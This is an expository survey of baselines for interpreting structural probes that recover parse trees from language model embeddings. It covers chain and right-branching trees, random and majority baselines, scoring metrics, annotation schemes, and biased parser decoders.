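# Baselines for recovering parse trees from embeddings: untrained networks, context-free word vectors and word order

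## Reading a parse tree out of word vectors

A neural language model represents each word of a sentence as a vector, or embedding, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Earlier tools such as word2vec and fastText store one static vector per word, so "bark" gets the same numbers in a sentence about dogs as in one about trees. Models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute contextual vectors, which depend on the rest of the sentence or, in left-to-right models, on the words so far.

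These models train on raw text by predicting hidden or upcoming words, without being shown any grammatical analysis. Since 2019 researchers have recovered fairly accurate parse trees from their vectors, and many have taken this as evidence that the models learned syntax. But linking every word to its neighbour, starting from static vectors, or running the same procedure on an untrained network also recovers a good part of each tree. These comparison procedures are baselines, and a high score is stronger evidence of learned syntax the further it exceeds them.

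### Trees and probes

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to its head, the word it depends on. The main verb has no head, so a sentence of n words has n − 1 links. The table lists the five links in "the dog near the trees barks" under Universal Dependencies (UD), an annotation scheme with 37 types of relation. It also gives the linear distance between the two words in each link, which is how many positions apart they are.

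| Link | Relation | Linear distance |
|---|---|---|
| the – dog | determiner | 1 |
| dog – barks | subject | 4 |
| dog – trees | nominal modifier | 3 |
| near – trees | preposition (case) | 2 |
| the – trees | determiner | 1 |

The parse tree records dependencies between words that word order can hide. "Trees" stands right beside "barks", but the subject of "barks" is "dog", which is why the verb is singular. Working out these dependencies might therefore help a model predict words. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* makes this argument with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". It contains the string "the store was out of food", and a reader who took that string as a clause would expect the wrong continuation.

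Linguists have some freedom in drawing the links. Under the Universal Dependencies *case* guideline, an English preposition depends on the noun it introduces, which is why "near" depends on "trees". The older Stanford Dependencies scheme puts the preposition between the two nouns, linking "dog" to "near" and "near" to "trees". A recovered tree is therefore right or wrong only relative to a scheme and a treebank, a corpus of sentences that annotators have parsed by hand under that scheme.

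A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a linguistic property from another model's vectors. The researcher freezes the language model, collects its vectors for the sentences of a treebank, trains the probe on one part of the treebank and tests it on another. A good test score shows that the property can be extracted from the vectors. It does not by itself show where the property came from, since the probe may have learned much of what it needs from the thousands of annotated examples it was trained on. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low, and what it should be compared with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts probing among the methods that produce plausible findings even on networks with random weights, and recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network before believing a result.

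### The structural probe

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) proposed the probe that most of this literature builds on. Earlier probes mostly tested for properties of single words or pairs of words, such as whether a word is a noun. To recover the whole tree at once, Hewitt and Manning represented it as distances between words.

The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the example, "dog" and "barks" are at distance 1, while "near" and "barks" are at distance 3, by way of "trees" and "dog". Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* that the distances and the undirected tree determine each other. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 gives the tree, and counting links along the tree gives the distances. So if distances between word vectors matched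 tree distances, we could recover the undirected tree from the vectors.

Raw vectors could hardly match, because they also have to carry meaning, tense, topic and much else. The probe therefore first applies a linear map, which can discard or stretch directions in the space. Write h_i for the vector of the i-th word at some layer of the model. The probe consists of one matrix B and nothing more, and its predicted tree distance between words i and j is

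‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

that is: subtract one vector from the other, multiply the difference by B, square the entries of the result and add them up. Training adjusts B by gradient descent so as to minimise

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_(i,j) | d(w_i, w_j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

where s runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in the sentence, and d(w_i, w_j) is the true tree distance between words i and j. The inner sum adds up the absolute errors over all pairs of words. A sentence of |s| words has |s|² ordered pairs, so the division keeps long sentences from dominating. The same B has to serve every sentence, which makes the hypothesis a demanding one: there must be a single fixed region of the vector space in which all trees appear as distances.

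For a new sentence, the trained probe predicts a distance between each pair of words, and these distances are never whole numbers. The predicted parse tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length. Prim's algorithm finds it by starting at any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link to a word not yet in the tree.

### Why the distance is squared

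Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better, and they left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, supplied one. Give each link of the tree its own coordinate. Place the main verb at zero, and reach every other word by copying the position of its head and adding 1 on the coordinate that belongs to the link between them. With the coordinates in the order barks–dog, dog–the, dog–trees, trees–near, trees–the, the example becomes:

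| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| barks | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| the (before "dog") | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| trees | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| near | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
| the (before "trees") | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) |

The vectors for "near" and "barks" differ by 1 on three coordinates, so by Pythagoras their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the length of the path between them. The same holds for every pair of words in every tree, because each link in a path adds a unit step at right angles to all the others.

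Unsquared distance cannot do this even for a sentence this short. "Dog" has three neighbours in the tree: the first "the", "trees" and "barks". Each must be 1 away from "dog" and 2 away from the other two. Since "the" and "barks" are 2 apart and each is 1 from "dog", "dog" must be the midpoint of the line between them. It must also be the midpoint between "the" and "trees". But then "barks" and "trees" occupy the same point, when they should be 2 apart. Coenen and colleagues give this proof for any word with three neighbours, so the only trees that fit unsquared distance are chains.

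The construction needs n − 1 dimensions for n words, so 64 dimensions can hold an exact tree of 65 words. The steps need not be exactly perpendicular. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and Coenen and colleagues show that a tree built from random steps comes out approximately right. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the possibility that the probe succeeds because the difference between two linked words' vectors encodes the relation between them, with adjective-to-noun steps pointing one way and subject-to-verb steps another. Real vectors match the ideal only loosely. In BERT-large, the average squared length of a link, which should be 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the type of relation.

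### Scoring a recovered tree

The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of the treebank's links that also occur in the recovered tree. It ignores which word in a linked pair is the head and what the relation is. Hewitt and Manning exclude punctuation from the count.

Suppose a probe gets every distance in the example exactly right except two. It puts "barks" at 1.4 from "dog", where the truth is 1, and at 1.2 from "trees", where the truth is 2. Prim's algorithm, starting from "dog", joins the other four words correctly. Then it looks for the shortest link to "barks", finds "trees" at 1.2 ahead of "dog" at 1.4, and attaches the verb to the wrong noun:

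- the – dog: correct
- dog – trees: correct
- near – trees: correct
- the – trees: correct
- trees – barks: wrong, since the treebank has dog – barks

Recovering four of the five links gives a UUAS of 80. The missed link is the one to the subject of the sentence, arguably the most important, but missing it lowers UUAS only as much as missing the link to an article would.

The second score, DSpr., uses the predicted distances directly, without a spanning tree. For each word, it takes the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true distances to the other words. This correlation is 1 if both sets of distances rank those words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Hewitt and Manning average the correlations over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words, so that very short and very long sentences do not skew the result. In the example, the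 correlation is about 0.81 for "barks", higher for the other words, and about 0.95 for the sentence as a whole.

The two scores can therefore disagree, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues found. They trained a matrix of the same size as the structural probe's, but with a standard parsing objective, which rewards correct trees regardless of the exact distance between words far apart. On the same multilingual BERT vectors, it scored 11.1 points higher than the structural probe on UUAS in English, but lower on DSpr. in all nine languages they tested. They tentatively recommend UUAS, mainly because parsing researchers have long used it and understand it. The 11-point gain came without any change to the language model, which is a reason to be cautious about treating any single score as the amount of syntax a model contains.

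### What trained models score

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018, and the two sizes of BERT. They used the Penn Treebank (PTB), a hand-parsed corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text, and converted its phrase structures to Stanford Dependencies. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so they averaged the pieces' vectors. They trained a separate probe on each layer. The middle layers did best, with DSpr. between 0.83 and 0.86 at layer 7 of BERT-base, layer 15 of BERT-large, and the first layer above the word vectors in ELMo. A companion probe, which estimates a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector, identified the sentence's main word about 90 percent of the time in BERT-large.

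Seven years later, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on five models in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, again using the Penn Treebank and Stanford Dependencies. They probed each model at up to 46 depths, and the table gives the best result for each.

| Model | UUAS, 2019 (test set) | UUAS, 2026 (development set) |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 77.0 | – |
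| BERT-base | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| BERT-large | 82.5 | – |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | – | 78.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | – | 78.3 |
| GPT-2 | – | 77.6 |
| ModernBERT-base | – | 76.2 |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the later scores come from the portion of the treebank that the researchers also used to pick the best layer. The later probes also used a matrix B with 64 rows, while the 2019 probes had as many rows as the vectors have entries. That second difference probably matters little, since Hewitt and Manning had found no gain beyond 64 or 128 rows. The original result still clearly holds, and it extends to models with a different design. GPT-2 and GPT-J compute each word's vector only from that word and the ones before it, so their vector for "dog" contains nothing about "barks", and any trace of the link between the two can first appear in the vector for "barks". Even so, they score only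 three or four points below BERT-base. Size does not help much here, since GPT-J, with six billion parameters, is many times larger than BERT-base and scores lower.

Scores vary far more between treebanks than between models. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on thirteen recent models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using English web text annotated under UD. The best layers reached a UUAS of 56 to 67 and a DSpr. of 0.65 to 0.76. The texts, the annotation and details of the training all differ between studies, so these scores are weak evidence that newer models contain less syntax than ELMo did. The annotation scheme alone is unlikely to be the cause, since Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*,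 had reached 80.1 for English on UD trees. No model appears in both of the 2026 studies, which makes it hard to separate the causes. Judging whether 67 is a good score on Chen and Chin's treebank would require a baseline score there from the same probe.

### What a baseline has to supply

Hewitt and Manning recognized from the start that their probe needed to be compared with baselines. Their probe for BERT-large has a 1024-by-1024 matrix, with over a million adjustable numbers, and the training portion of the treebank has about 800,000 links to fit them to. Such a probe might learn to parse from any reasonably informative vectors, and its score would then reflect the treebank more than BERT.

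Comparing against meaningless vectors would not settle this, because almost any vectors would do better than noise. They wanted baselines that encode features useful for training a parser but cannot parse by themselves. Word order and word identity are both such features; an article, for example, nearly always attaches to a noun. They chose four baselines. The first links each word to the next in a chain and uses no vectors. The second uses ELMo's word vectors before any context has been added. The third blends each of those vectors with its neighbours' by a fixed formula, and the fourth passes the original vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights.

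The criterion is sensible but imperfect. "Unable to parse" describes the source of the vectors, but the probe still trains on real trees, so a baseline's score reflects both the information in the vectors and what the probe learns to do with it. The baselines are useful for comparison because the trained model's score also reflects both. If the probe could parse from any informative input, the baselines would have scored about as well as BERT. Instead, the four scored between 27 and 60 UUAS, well above zero but below BERT-large's 82.5.

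## Linking each word to the next one

The chain is the simplest of the four baselines. For "the dog near the trees barks", it consists of the–dog, dog–near, near–the, the–trees and trees–barks. The UD tree contains only the–dog and the–trees of these, so the chain recovers two of the tree's five links and has a UUAS of 40.

The chain's UUAS always equals the share of the treebank's links that join neighbouring words (those at linear distance 1), because the chain links every pair of neighbours and no other pair. The score therefore depends only on the sentences and their annotation.

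On the PTB test set, Hewitt and Manning measured a chain score of 48.9. In *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) found that 49 percent of links in the treebank's development portion were at distance 1, roughly 22 percent at distance 2 and 11 percent at distance 3. Their chain score was also 49, as it must be by the proof. Small differences in preparing the data can shift the score, such as whether two words with a comma between them count as neighbours. On one English treebank, the chain scored 42 in Hoover and colleagues' version and 40 in an earlier paper's.

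The chain also has a DSpr., because the path from word i to word j has |i − j| links, which is their linear distance. On PTB its DSpr. is 0.58, so words far apart in a sentence also tend to be far apart in its tree. The BERT-large probe with the best UUAS has a DSpr. of 0.86. The example sentence is unusual in that its chain has a DSpr. of only about 0.12, partly because four positions separate "dog" from "barks" although the tree links them directly.

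Hewitt and Manning expected any model that encodes word positions to be able to match the chain baseline. UUAS does not measure how often a method finds the main word of a sentence. The chain baseline finds it in 2.9 percent of sentences, while their depth probe on BERT-large finds it in about 90 percent.

### What chance would give

A random tree scores far lower than the chain. A tree on n words has n − 1 links, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of words that a link could join. If all trees are equally likely, every pair has the same probability of forming a link, which must be

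(n − 1) / [n(n − 1)/2] = 2/n

Each treebank link therefore appears in the random tree with probability 2/n, so the expected UUAS is also 2/n. That is 33 percent for the six-word example, 10 percent for a sentence of 20 words and 5 percent for one of 40.

Counting the trees gives the same answer. By Cayley's formula, n words can form n^(n−2) undirected trees. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) uses the formula to show how few trees a short sentence allows. Five words can form 125 trees with four links each, or 500 links in all. These links are spread evenly over the ten pairs of words, so each pair is linked in 50 of the 125 trees, or two fifths.

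Hoover and colleagues' random trees scored 9 on PTB sentences that average about 21 words, close to what the formula predicts. The score rose to 22 when they allowed only projective trees, whose links do not cross when drawn above the sentence. Most dependency trees in natural language are projective. The restriction favours short links. About a third of the links in the random projective trees joined neighbouring words, compared with about a tenth in the unrestricted ones.

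### Why so many links are short

Half the links in real English trees join neighbours, so the ban on crossing links cannot be the whole explanation. Real links are also shorter on average than those in random trees. In a uniformly random tree over n words, the average link spans (n + 1)/3 positions, or 7 in a sentence of 20 words. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) reports averages from 2.2 in Korean to 4.2 in Arabic across UD treebanks in 13 languages.

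Linguists call this tendency dependency-length minimisation, and usually explain it by the limits of human memory. Someone who hears "the dog near the trees barks" has to keep "dog" in mind until the verb. The longer the wait, the more the memory can fade and the more other nouns can interfere with it. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) cites psycholinguistic experiments that fit this account, in which people confuse singular and plural verbs more often when the verb is farther from its subject.

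Speakers can shorten links by the word order they choose. In "she looked up the word that her teacher had mentioned", "looked" is one position from "up" and three from "word". Moving "up" to the end of the sentence puts "looked" two positions from "word" but eight from "up", so the total length of the two links grows from 4 positions to 10. Most English speakers would find the second version awkward.

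Hoover and colleagues also tested how much the right mixture of link lengths helps by itself. For each sentence they drew random trees with exactly as many links of each length as the true tree, and these scored 37. The chain scored 12 points higher, even though it has no long links and so looks much less like a real parse, because UUAS rewards always linking neighbouring words.

### How the annotation scheme moves the baseline

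Because the chain score is a property of the annotated treebank, it changes when linguists draw the links differently. The example has one link that differs between UD and Stanford Dependencies:

| UD link | Linear distance | Stanford link | Linear distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the – dog | 1 | the – dog | 1 |
| dog – barks | 4 | dog – barks | 4 |
| dog – trees | 3 | dog – near | 1 |
| near – trees | 2 | near – trees | 2 |
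| the – trees | 1 | the – trees | 1 |

Under Stanford Dependencies, the chain recovers three of the five links in the same sentence, which raises its UUAS from 40 to 60. The tree is also taller, with four links on the longest path down from "barks", compared with three under UD.

Kulmizev and colleagues made a similar comparison on a larger scale, between UD and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which makes function words such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs into heads. For a sentence containing "has chased" and "from the room", UD makes "chased" the main word and links it directly to "room". SUD makes "has" the main word and links it to "chased", which links to "from", which links to "room". Averaged over the 13 languages, links are shorter in SUD than in UD (3.00 positions versus 3.14), and trees are taller (5.91 links versus 4.20).

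Both changes make the trees more like chains, which have the shortest possible links and, when the first word is the root, the greatest possible height. Kulmizev and colleagues did not report chain scores, but the chain would probably score higher under SUD in most of these languages, although a shorter average link does not guarantee that more links join neighbouring words.

Scores from trained models moved the other way. Kulmizev and colleagues combined distance and depth probes to recover directed trees, and scored them by UAS, the percentage of words with the right head. With multilingual BERT, UD scored 3 points higher than SUD at layer 7 and 4 points higher with a weighted average of the layers. Across languages, UD's advantage had a correlation of 0.82 with how much height SUD adds to the tree. Fully supervised parsers scored almost the same on both schemes (89.9 for UD and 89.6 for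 SUD), so SUD trees are not simply harder to learn.

When the annotation scheme changes, a trained model's lead over the chain can shrink both because the model's score falls and because the chain's rises. The chain's score of 48.9 on PTB is therefore the wrong baseline for scores on UD trees. In Hoover and colleagues' UD-annotated data for 20 languages, the chain's score ranges from 42 in English to 58 in Arabic. The UUAS of 56 to 67 that Chen and Chin found for recent models on English web text should probably be compared with a chain score nearer 42 than 49.

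### Better guesses from word order alone

The chain predicts the same tree for every sentence of a given length, and it is not the best such tree. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell find a better one by counting. Their majority baseline works as follows:

1. Sort the training sentences into bins by length.
2. For each length n, count how often the treebank links position 1 to position 2, position 1 to position 3, and so on for every pair of positions.
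3. Find the spanning tree with the largest total count. Prim's algorithm does this once the counts have their signs reversed.
4. Predict this tree for every test sentence of length n, whatever its words.

Suppose the training set has ten four-word sentences, and hence 30 links, with these counts:

| Positions | 1–2 | 3–4 | 2–4 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

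The majority tree links words 1–2 and 3–4, then joins the two pairs with 2–4, which occurs 6 times in the training trees, rather than 2–3, which occurs 4 times. It fits sentences like "dogs chase the cat", where "chase" links to "cat" and skips the article. It recovers 22 of the 30 training links, while the chain recovers 20.

On the training sentences, the majority tree never does worse than the chain, because the chain is one of the candidate trees. No other method that predicts one fixed tree per length can do better there. This guarantee does not extend to new sentences when a length bin holds few examples, so Hall Maudslay and Cotterell use the chain for sentences longer than 40 words.

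They compared the baseline with structural probes on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, using English web text annotated under UD. The chain had a DSpr. of 0.584, almost the same as on PTB. BERT beat the majority tree by only 0.078 and RoBERTa beat it by 0.074, whereas in Hewitt and Manning's figures for PTB, BERT-large beat the chain by 0.28. The studies differ in treebank and training as well as in baseline, so the stronger baseline accounts for only some of the difference between these leads.

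Diego-Simón and colleagues define a different order-only baseline. They set the predicted distance between words i and j to

|i − j| + ε_ij

where ε_ij is a small random number, drawn separately for each pair, and then take the minimum spanning tree as usual. If the random numbers all lie within a range narrower than 1, every pair of neighbours remains closer than every other pair, and the result is exactly the chain. Larger noise replaces some neighbour links with links between words two positions apart. That lowers the score on average: by Hoover and colleagues' counts, PTB links about 49 percent of neighbouring pairs but only about 24 percent of pairs two apart. The noisy version is thus no stronger than the chain, though it does imitate a model whose record of word positions is imprecise.

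Diego-Simón and colleagues report that probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large perform far better than linear distance. They also find that the probes are biased toward linking nearby words, and suggest that this is partly because links at distance 1 are so common in the training trees.

### The chain as a hurdle for unsupervised parsers

Researchers compared parsers with the chain long before anyone probed a language model. In unsupervised parsing, a program has to work out the structure of sentences from text without seeing any annotated trees. *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* (Klein and Manning, 2004) lists the undirected accuracy of several systems on the PTB's *Wall Street Journal* text. Linking adjacent words scored 53.2, compared with 39.7 for a system trained on more than 30 million words of news and 44.7 for another modelled on work from 1992.

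Klein and Manning attributed the score of 39.7 to the system's tendency to link words that often occur together, such as "congress" and "bill", whether or not one depended on the other. Topically related nouns often predict each other better than a preposition predicts its object. The score was below their random baseline of 41.7, which is much higher than 2/n. They drew their random structures only from rooted trees without crossing links, and also counted the link between the main word and a root marker.

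Klein and Manning's own model uses parts of speech instead of words. It builds a tree outward from each head, deciding on each side whether to add another dependent or stop. This decision depends on whether the head already has a dependent on that side, so the model can learn that a verb usually has one subject, which the earlier systems could not represent. It scored 54.4 on the full text, about one point above the chain, and 63.7 on sentences of up to ten words, where the chain scored 56.7. To their knowledge, it was the first published system to beat the chain.

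Even this model had some help from linear distance, because Klein and Manning started its training from a rough guess in which nearby words were more likely to be linked. Its score also depended on the treebank's annotation convention. When they changed the convention so that articles head noun phrases, as many linguists prefer, the score on short sentences rose from 63.7 to 67.9.

Hoover and colleagues returned to the old idea with modern language models. They asked whether the words that most strongly predict each other, given the rest of the sentence, are the ones that a parse tree links. BERT can estimate this directly, because it trains by filling in hidden words. For "barks" and "dog", the procedure hides "barks" and reads off the probability that BERT assigns to it, then hides "dog" as well and reads off the probability again. The strength of the dependence is

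log [ p(barks | the rest of the sentence) / p(barks | the rest without "dog") ]

If revealing "dog" raises the probability of "barks" from 0.001 to 0.02, the score is log 20, or about 3. Hoover and colleagues added the scores for the two directions and took the projective tree with the highest total. No probe is involved, and no annotated trees enter the calculation. They scored the results on 1,700 PTB sentences under Stanford Dependencies:

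| Source of the tree | UUAS |
|---|---|
| Random projective tree | 22 |
| BART-large | 38 |
| word2vec (static vectors) | 39 |
| XLNet-large | 41 |
| XLM | 42 |
| XLNet-base | 45 |
| BERT-base | 46 |
| BERT-large | 47 |
| DistilBERT | 48 |
| Chain | 49 |

All the language models beat chance by a wide margin, but none beat the chain. BERT-large came close mainly because its trees resembled the chain. They contained 81 percent of the true links between neighbours but only 13 percent of the longer ones, compared with 10 percent for random projective trees. Ignoring the sign of the scores raised DistilBERT to 50 percent, but Hoover and colleagues doubted that this variant made sense, since it also links words that make each other less likely. With multilingual BERT, the trees scored below the chain in 12 of 20 languages, level with it in two, and at most 4 points above it in six.

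They also tried to rule out simpler explanations. Measuring dependence between parts of speech instead of words did not help, which counts against the idea that word meanings were obscuring the syntax. A recurrent network also trained to reconstruct PTB trees scored 45, compared with 44 for an ordinary one. BERT-base's score peaked after about 100,000 training steps, while the model kept improving at predicting words.

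These results show that strong statistical dependence between two words poorly predicts whether a parse tree links them. The method uses only BERT's output probabilities, so the results don't rule out syntax in its vectors. A related method by Wu and colleagues, which hides one word and measures how much another word's vector changes, scored 52 on an English UD treebank, where they reported 40 for the chain. A structural probe on BERT-base scores about 80 on PTB, but it is trained on thousands of annotated trees.

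## Right-branching trees and built-in bias in phrase-structure tests

Many tests of learned syntax use constituency trees instead of dependency trees. A constituency tree groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. In "she heard the dog", the noun phrase "the dog" sits inside the verb phrase "heard the dog", which sits inside the sentence:

[she [heard [the dog]]]

In these tests, the counterpart to the chain baseline is a right-branching tree, which groups each word with everything to its right, whatever the words are. For "she heard the dog", this gives the correct tree, [she [heard [the dog]]]. A left-branching tree groups each word with everything to its left, which gives [[[she heard] the] dog] and misses both "the dog" and "heard the dog".

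The right-branching tree fails on "the dog near the trees barks", because the subject is long and the verb phrase is a single word. In the style of the Penn Treebank, the correct tree is

[[[the dog] [near [the trees]]] barks]

The table lists the phrases that each tree contains inside the sentence.

| Correct tree | Right-branching tree | Left-branching tree |
|---|---|---|
| the dog | trees barks | the dog (correct) |
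| the trees | the trees barks | the dog near |
| near the trees | near the trees barks | the dog near the |
| the dog near the trees | dog near the trees barks | the dog near the trees (correct) |

The usual score is F1. It combines precision P, the share of predicted phrases that the treebank contains, with recall R, the share of the treebank's phrases that the prediction contains:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

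When scoring, researchers usually leave out single words and the whole sentence, because every tree contains them. In the example, every tree has four phrases, so precision equals recall. F1 is 0 for the right-branching tree and 50 for the left-branching one.

A score of 100 is often impossible because most of the parsers below produce binary trees, which split every phrase in two, while treebank phrases can have more than two parts. For example, the Penn Treebank brackets "the big old dog" as one flat phrase of four words. A binary tree has to add two phrases inside it, and both count as errors. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017) therefore lists an upper bound for binary trees alongside its baselines.

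### Branching direction in English and Japanese

On the Penn Treebank (PTB) test set, right-branching trees have an F1 of 39.8 and left-branching trees have 9.0. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) reports 18.4 for random binary trees and 24.5 for balanced ones, which split each phrase near the middle.

A right-branching tree contains exactly the phrases that run to the end of the sentence. Its recall for any type of phrase is therefore the share of those phrases that end on the sentence's last word, which is about 72 percent for verb phrases and 25 percent for noun phrases. English usually puts the subject first and the verb's objects and modifiers after the verb, so the verb phrase tends to take up the rest of the sentence. Noun phrases can appear anywhere, so fewer of them end on the last word. A left-branching tree contains only phrases that begin on the first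 word. English sentences seldom open with a verb phrase, so its recall for verb phrases is about 1 percent.

The right-branching baseline's score also depends on the text, rising to about 57 on PTB sentences of up to ten words. Deleting punctuation, as most studies do, also raises the score. If a full stop counted as the last word, every right-branching phrase would include it, and almost all of them would be wrong.

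In Japanese and Korean the head comes at the end of its phrase, so the left-branching tree has the advantage instead. For example, "the dog near the trees" becomes *ki no chikaku no inu*, roughly "tree's vicinity's dog", with the structure [[[[ki no] chikaku] no] inu], which the left-branching tree matches completely. Maveli and Cohen (2021), in *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision*, describe the Keyaki Treebank of Japanese as strongly left-branching. To train their parser on examples of word groups that are not phrases, they therefore cut words off the start of Japanese sentences, rather than off the end as they did in English.

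A parser can match the baseline by learning only which way a language's trees tend to branch. *Cascading and Direct Approaches to Unsupervised Constituency Parsing on Spoken Sentences* (2023) describes a system that learns to parse from recorded speech. On English it scored 57.10, against 57.11 for right-branching trees, because it had learned to produce right-branching trees. On Korean, where left-branching trees scored 27.2 and right-branching ones 7.6, three of five training runs moved towards left-branching trees. The researchers suggest that the system learns the branching direction from the speech, since nothing in its design favours either direction.

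The 2017 paper defends parsers that fall short of the right-branching baseline. Because right-branching "encodes a significant fact about English structure", a parser that learns from raw text can have some success without beating the baseline. This defence is reasonable if the parser had to learn the branching direction from the text, but it doesn't hold if the researchers' procedure supplied it.

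### A decoder that leans to the right

That had happened with two well-known networks, PRPN (introduced in the 2017 paper) and ON-LSTM. Both are recurrent language models with extra machinery meant to keep track of phrases. ON-LSTM, for instance, ranks its memory cells, so that clearing a high-ranking cell forces it to clear the lower ones as well. The amount it forgets at each word serves as a score for how large a phrase has just ended. A separate algorithm, the decoder, then turns the scores into a tree:

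1. Find the word with the highest score.
2. Cut the sentence just before that word. If the word is already first, split it off from the rest.
3. Repeat within each part until only single words remain.

Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, found a flaw in this procedure. After a cut, the highest-scoring word comes first in the right-hand part and still has the highest score there. The next cut in that part must therefore always separate this word from everything after it, which is how a right-branching tree begins.

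The effect already appears with three words, which have only two possible trees. The decoder produces a right-branching tree if the first or second word has the highest score, and a left-branching tree if the third word does. With random scores, it therefore produces right-branching trees two times out of three.

The decoder also cannot produce some trees. Dyer and colleagues give the example [[some trees] [[grow branches] leftwards]], where the right-hand part begins with a phrase instead of a single word. The decoder can produce 13 of the 14 binary trees for five words. For ten words, their formula gives 2,327 of 4,862, which is less than half.

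They then applied the decoder to an ordinary LSTM, a recurrent network with no built-in mechanism for phrases, using the total amount it forgot at each word as the score. It reached an F1 of 47.0 on the PTB test set, compared with 47.7 for ON-LSTM. With a mirror-image decoder that favors left-branching trees, the same network's F1 was 33.8.

The lost bias may not account for all of that 13-point drop. The mirrored decoder cuts after the highest-scoring word instead of before it, so it may also put good cuts one position off. When Dyer and colleagues simulated the decoders on random scores, the right-leaning one averaged 19.9 and the left-leaning one 16.8, compared with 18.3 when every tree was equally likely. Still, *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling* (2020) confirms that ON-LSTM scores higher with the biased decoder than with an unbiased one.

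Dyer and colleagues point out that scoring the gaps between words, or whole spans of words, would remove the problem. Once the sentence is split at a gap, that gap belongs to neither part, so its score cannot determine the next split.

### Phrases from attention, with and without a bias

In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) applied such a gap-based decoder to eight pre-trained transformers without training a probe. In a transformer, each word's vector draws on other words' vectors in proportion to a set of attention weights. Kim and colleagues guessed that words in the same phrase have similar attention weights. They measured how much each word's attention weights, or its vector, differed from the next word's, and split the sentence at the largest difference first.

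In their results, the right-branching baseline scored 39.4. Only XLNet-base scored higher, at 40.1. GPT2-medium matched the baseline, and BERT-base scored 32.4. A version of XLNet-base with random weights scored about 20, close to the score for random trees.

They then added a right-branching bias on purpose. If d_i is the difference at gap i and the sentence has m gaps, the biased value is

d_i + λ · avg(d) · (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

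where avg(d) is the average difference in the sentence. With λ = 1.5, the first gap gains one and a half times the average and the last gains nothing, so early cuts become more likely. BERT-base rose to 42.3 and XLNet-base to 48.3. BERT-base's recall for verb phrases went from 28 to 49 percent. Kim and colleagues infer that the models had not properly captured the right-branching character of English, at least as far as this method could detect it.

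The biased scores still depend partly on the models. A very large λ would produce the right-branching tree itself, which scores 39.4, so XLNet-base's other nine points must come from information in its attention. Even without the bias, BERT-base found 63 percent of adverb phrases, compared with 38 percent for the baseline.

These results depended on annotated trees, which Kim and colleagues used to choose the best layer, attention head and distance measure for each model. This practice was common. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) examined several "unsupervised" parsers tuned on 1,700 parsed sentences, and proposed comparing them with a further baseline, an ordinary supervised parser trained on the same sentences.

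### Perturbed masking

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, wanted to avoid the doubts about trained probes, so they worked with BERT alone. For "dog" and "barks" in the example sentence, their method works as follows:

1. Hide "dog" and record the vector that BERT computes at its position.
2. Hide "barks" as well, and record the vector at the position of "dog" again.
3. Measure the distance between the two vectors. This is the impact of "barks" on "dog".
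4. Do the same for every ordered pair of words, 30 in this sentence, and collect the results in a matrix.

Wu and colleagues chose as the dependency tree the one with the greatest total impact among those without crossing links. They gave both the algorithm and the baselines the root word. On 1,000 English sentences with Universal Dependencies annotation, the trees had an unlabeled attachment score of 41.7. A chain in which every word depends on the next scored 35.0, and BERT with random weights scored 10.2.

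The method lost its lead over the chain in two variants, both of which scored below it. Allowing crossing links reduced the score to 33.2. Comparing the probability of the hidden word instead of its vector, much as Hoover and colleagues did, gave 34.1.

For constituency trees, they split each stretch of words at the point where average impact is high within the parts and low between them, then split each part the same way. To make the comparison with PRPN and ON-LSTM fair, they gave their parser the same right-branching bias. It scored 42.1 on the PTB test set, 2.3 points above right-branching trees. Without the bias, its score fell by 0.9 points, reducing the lead to 1.4.

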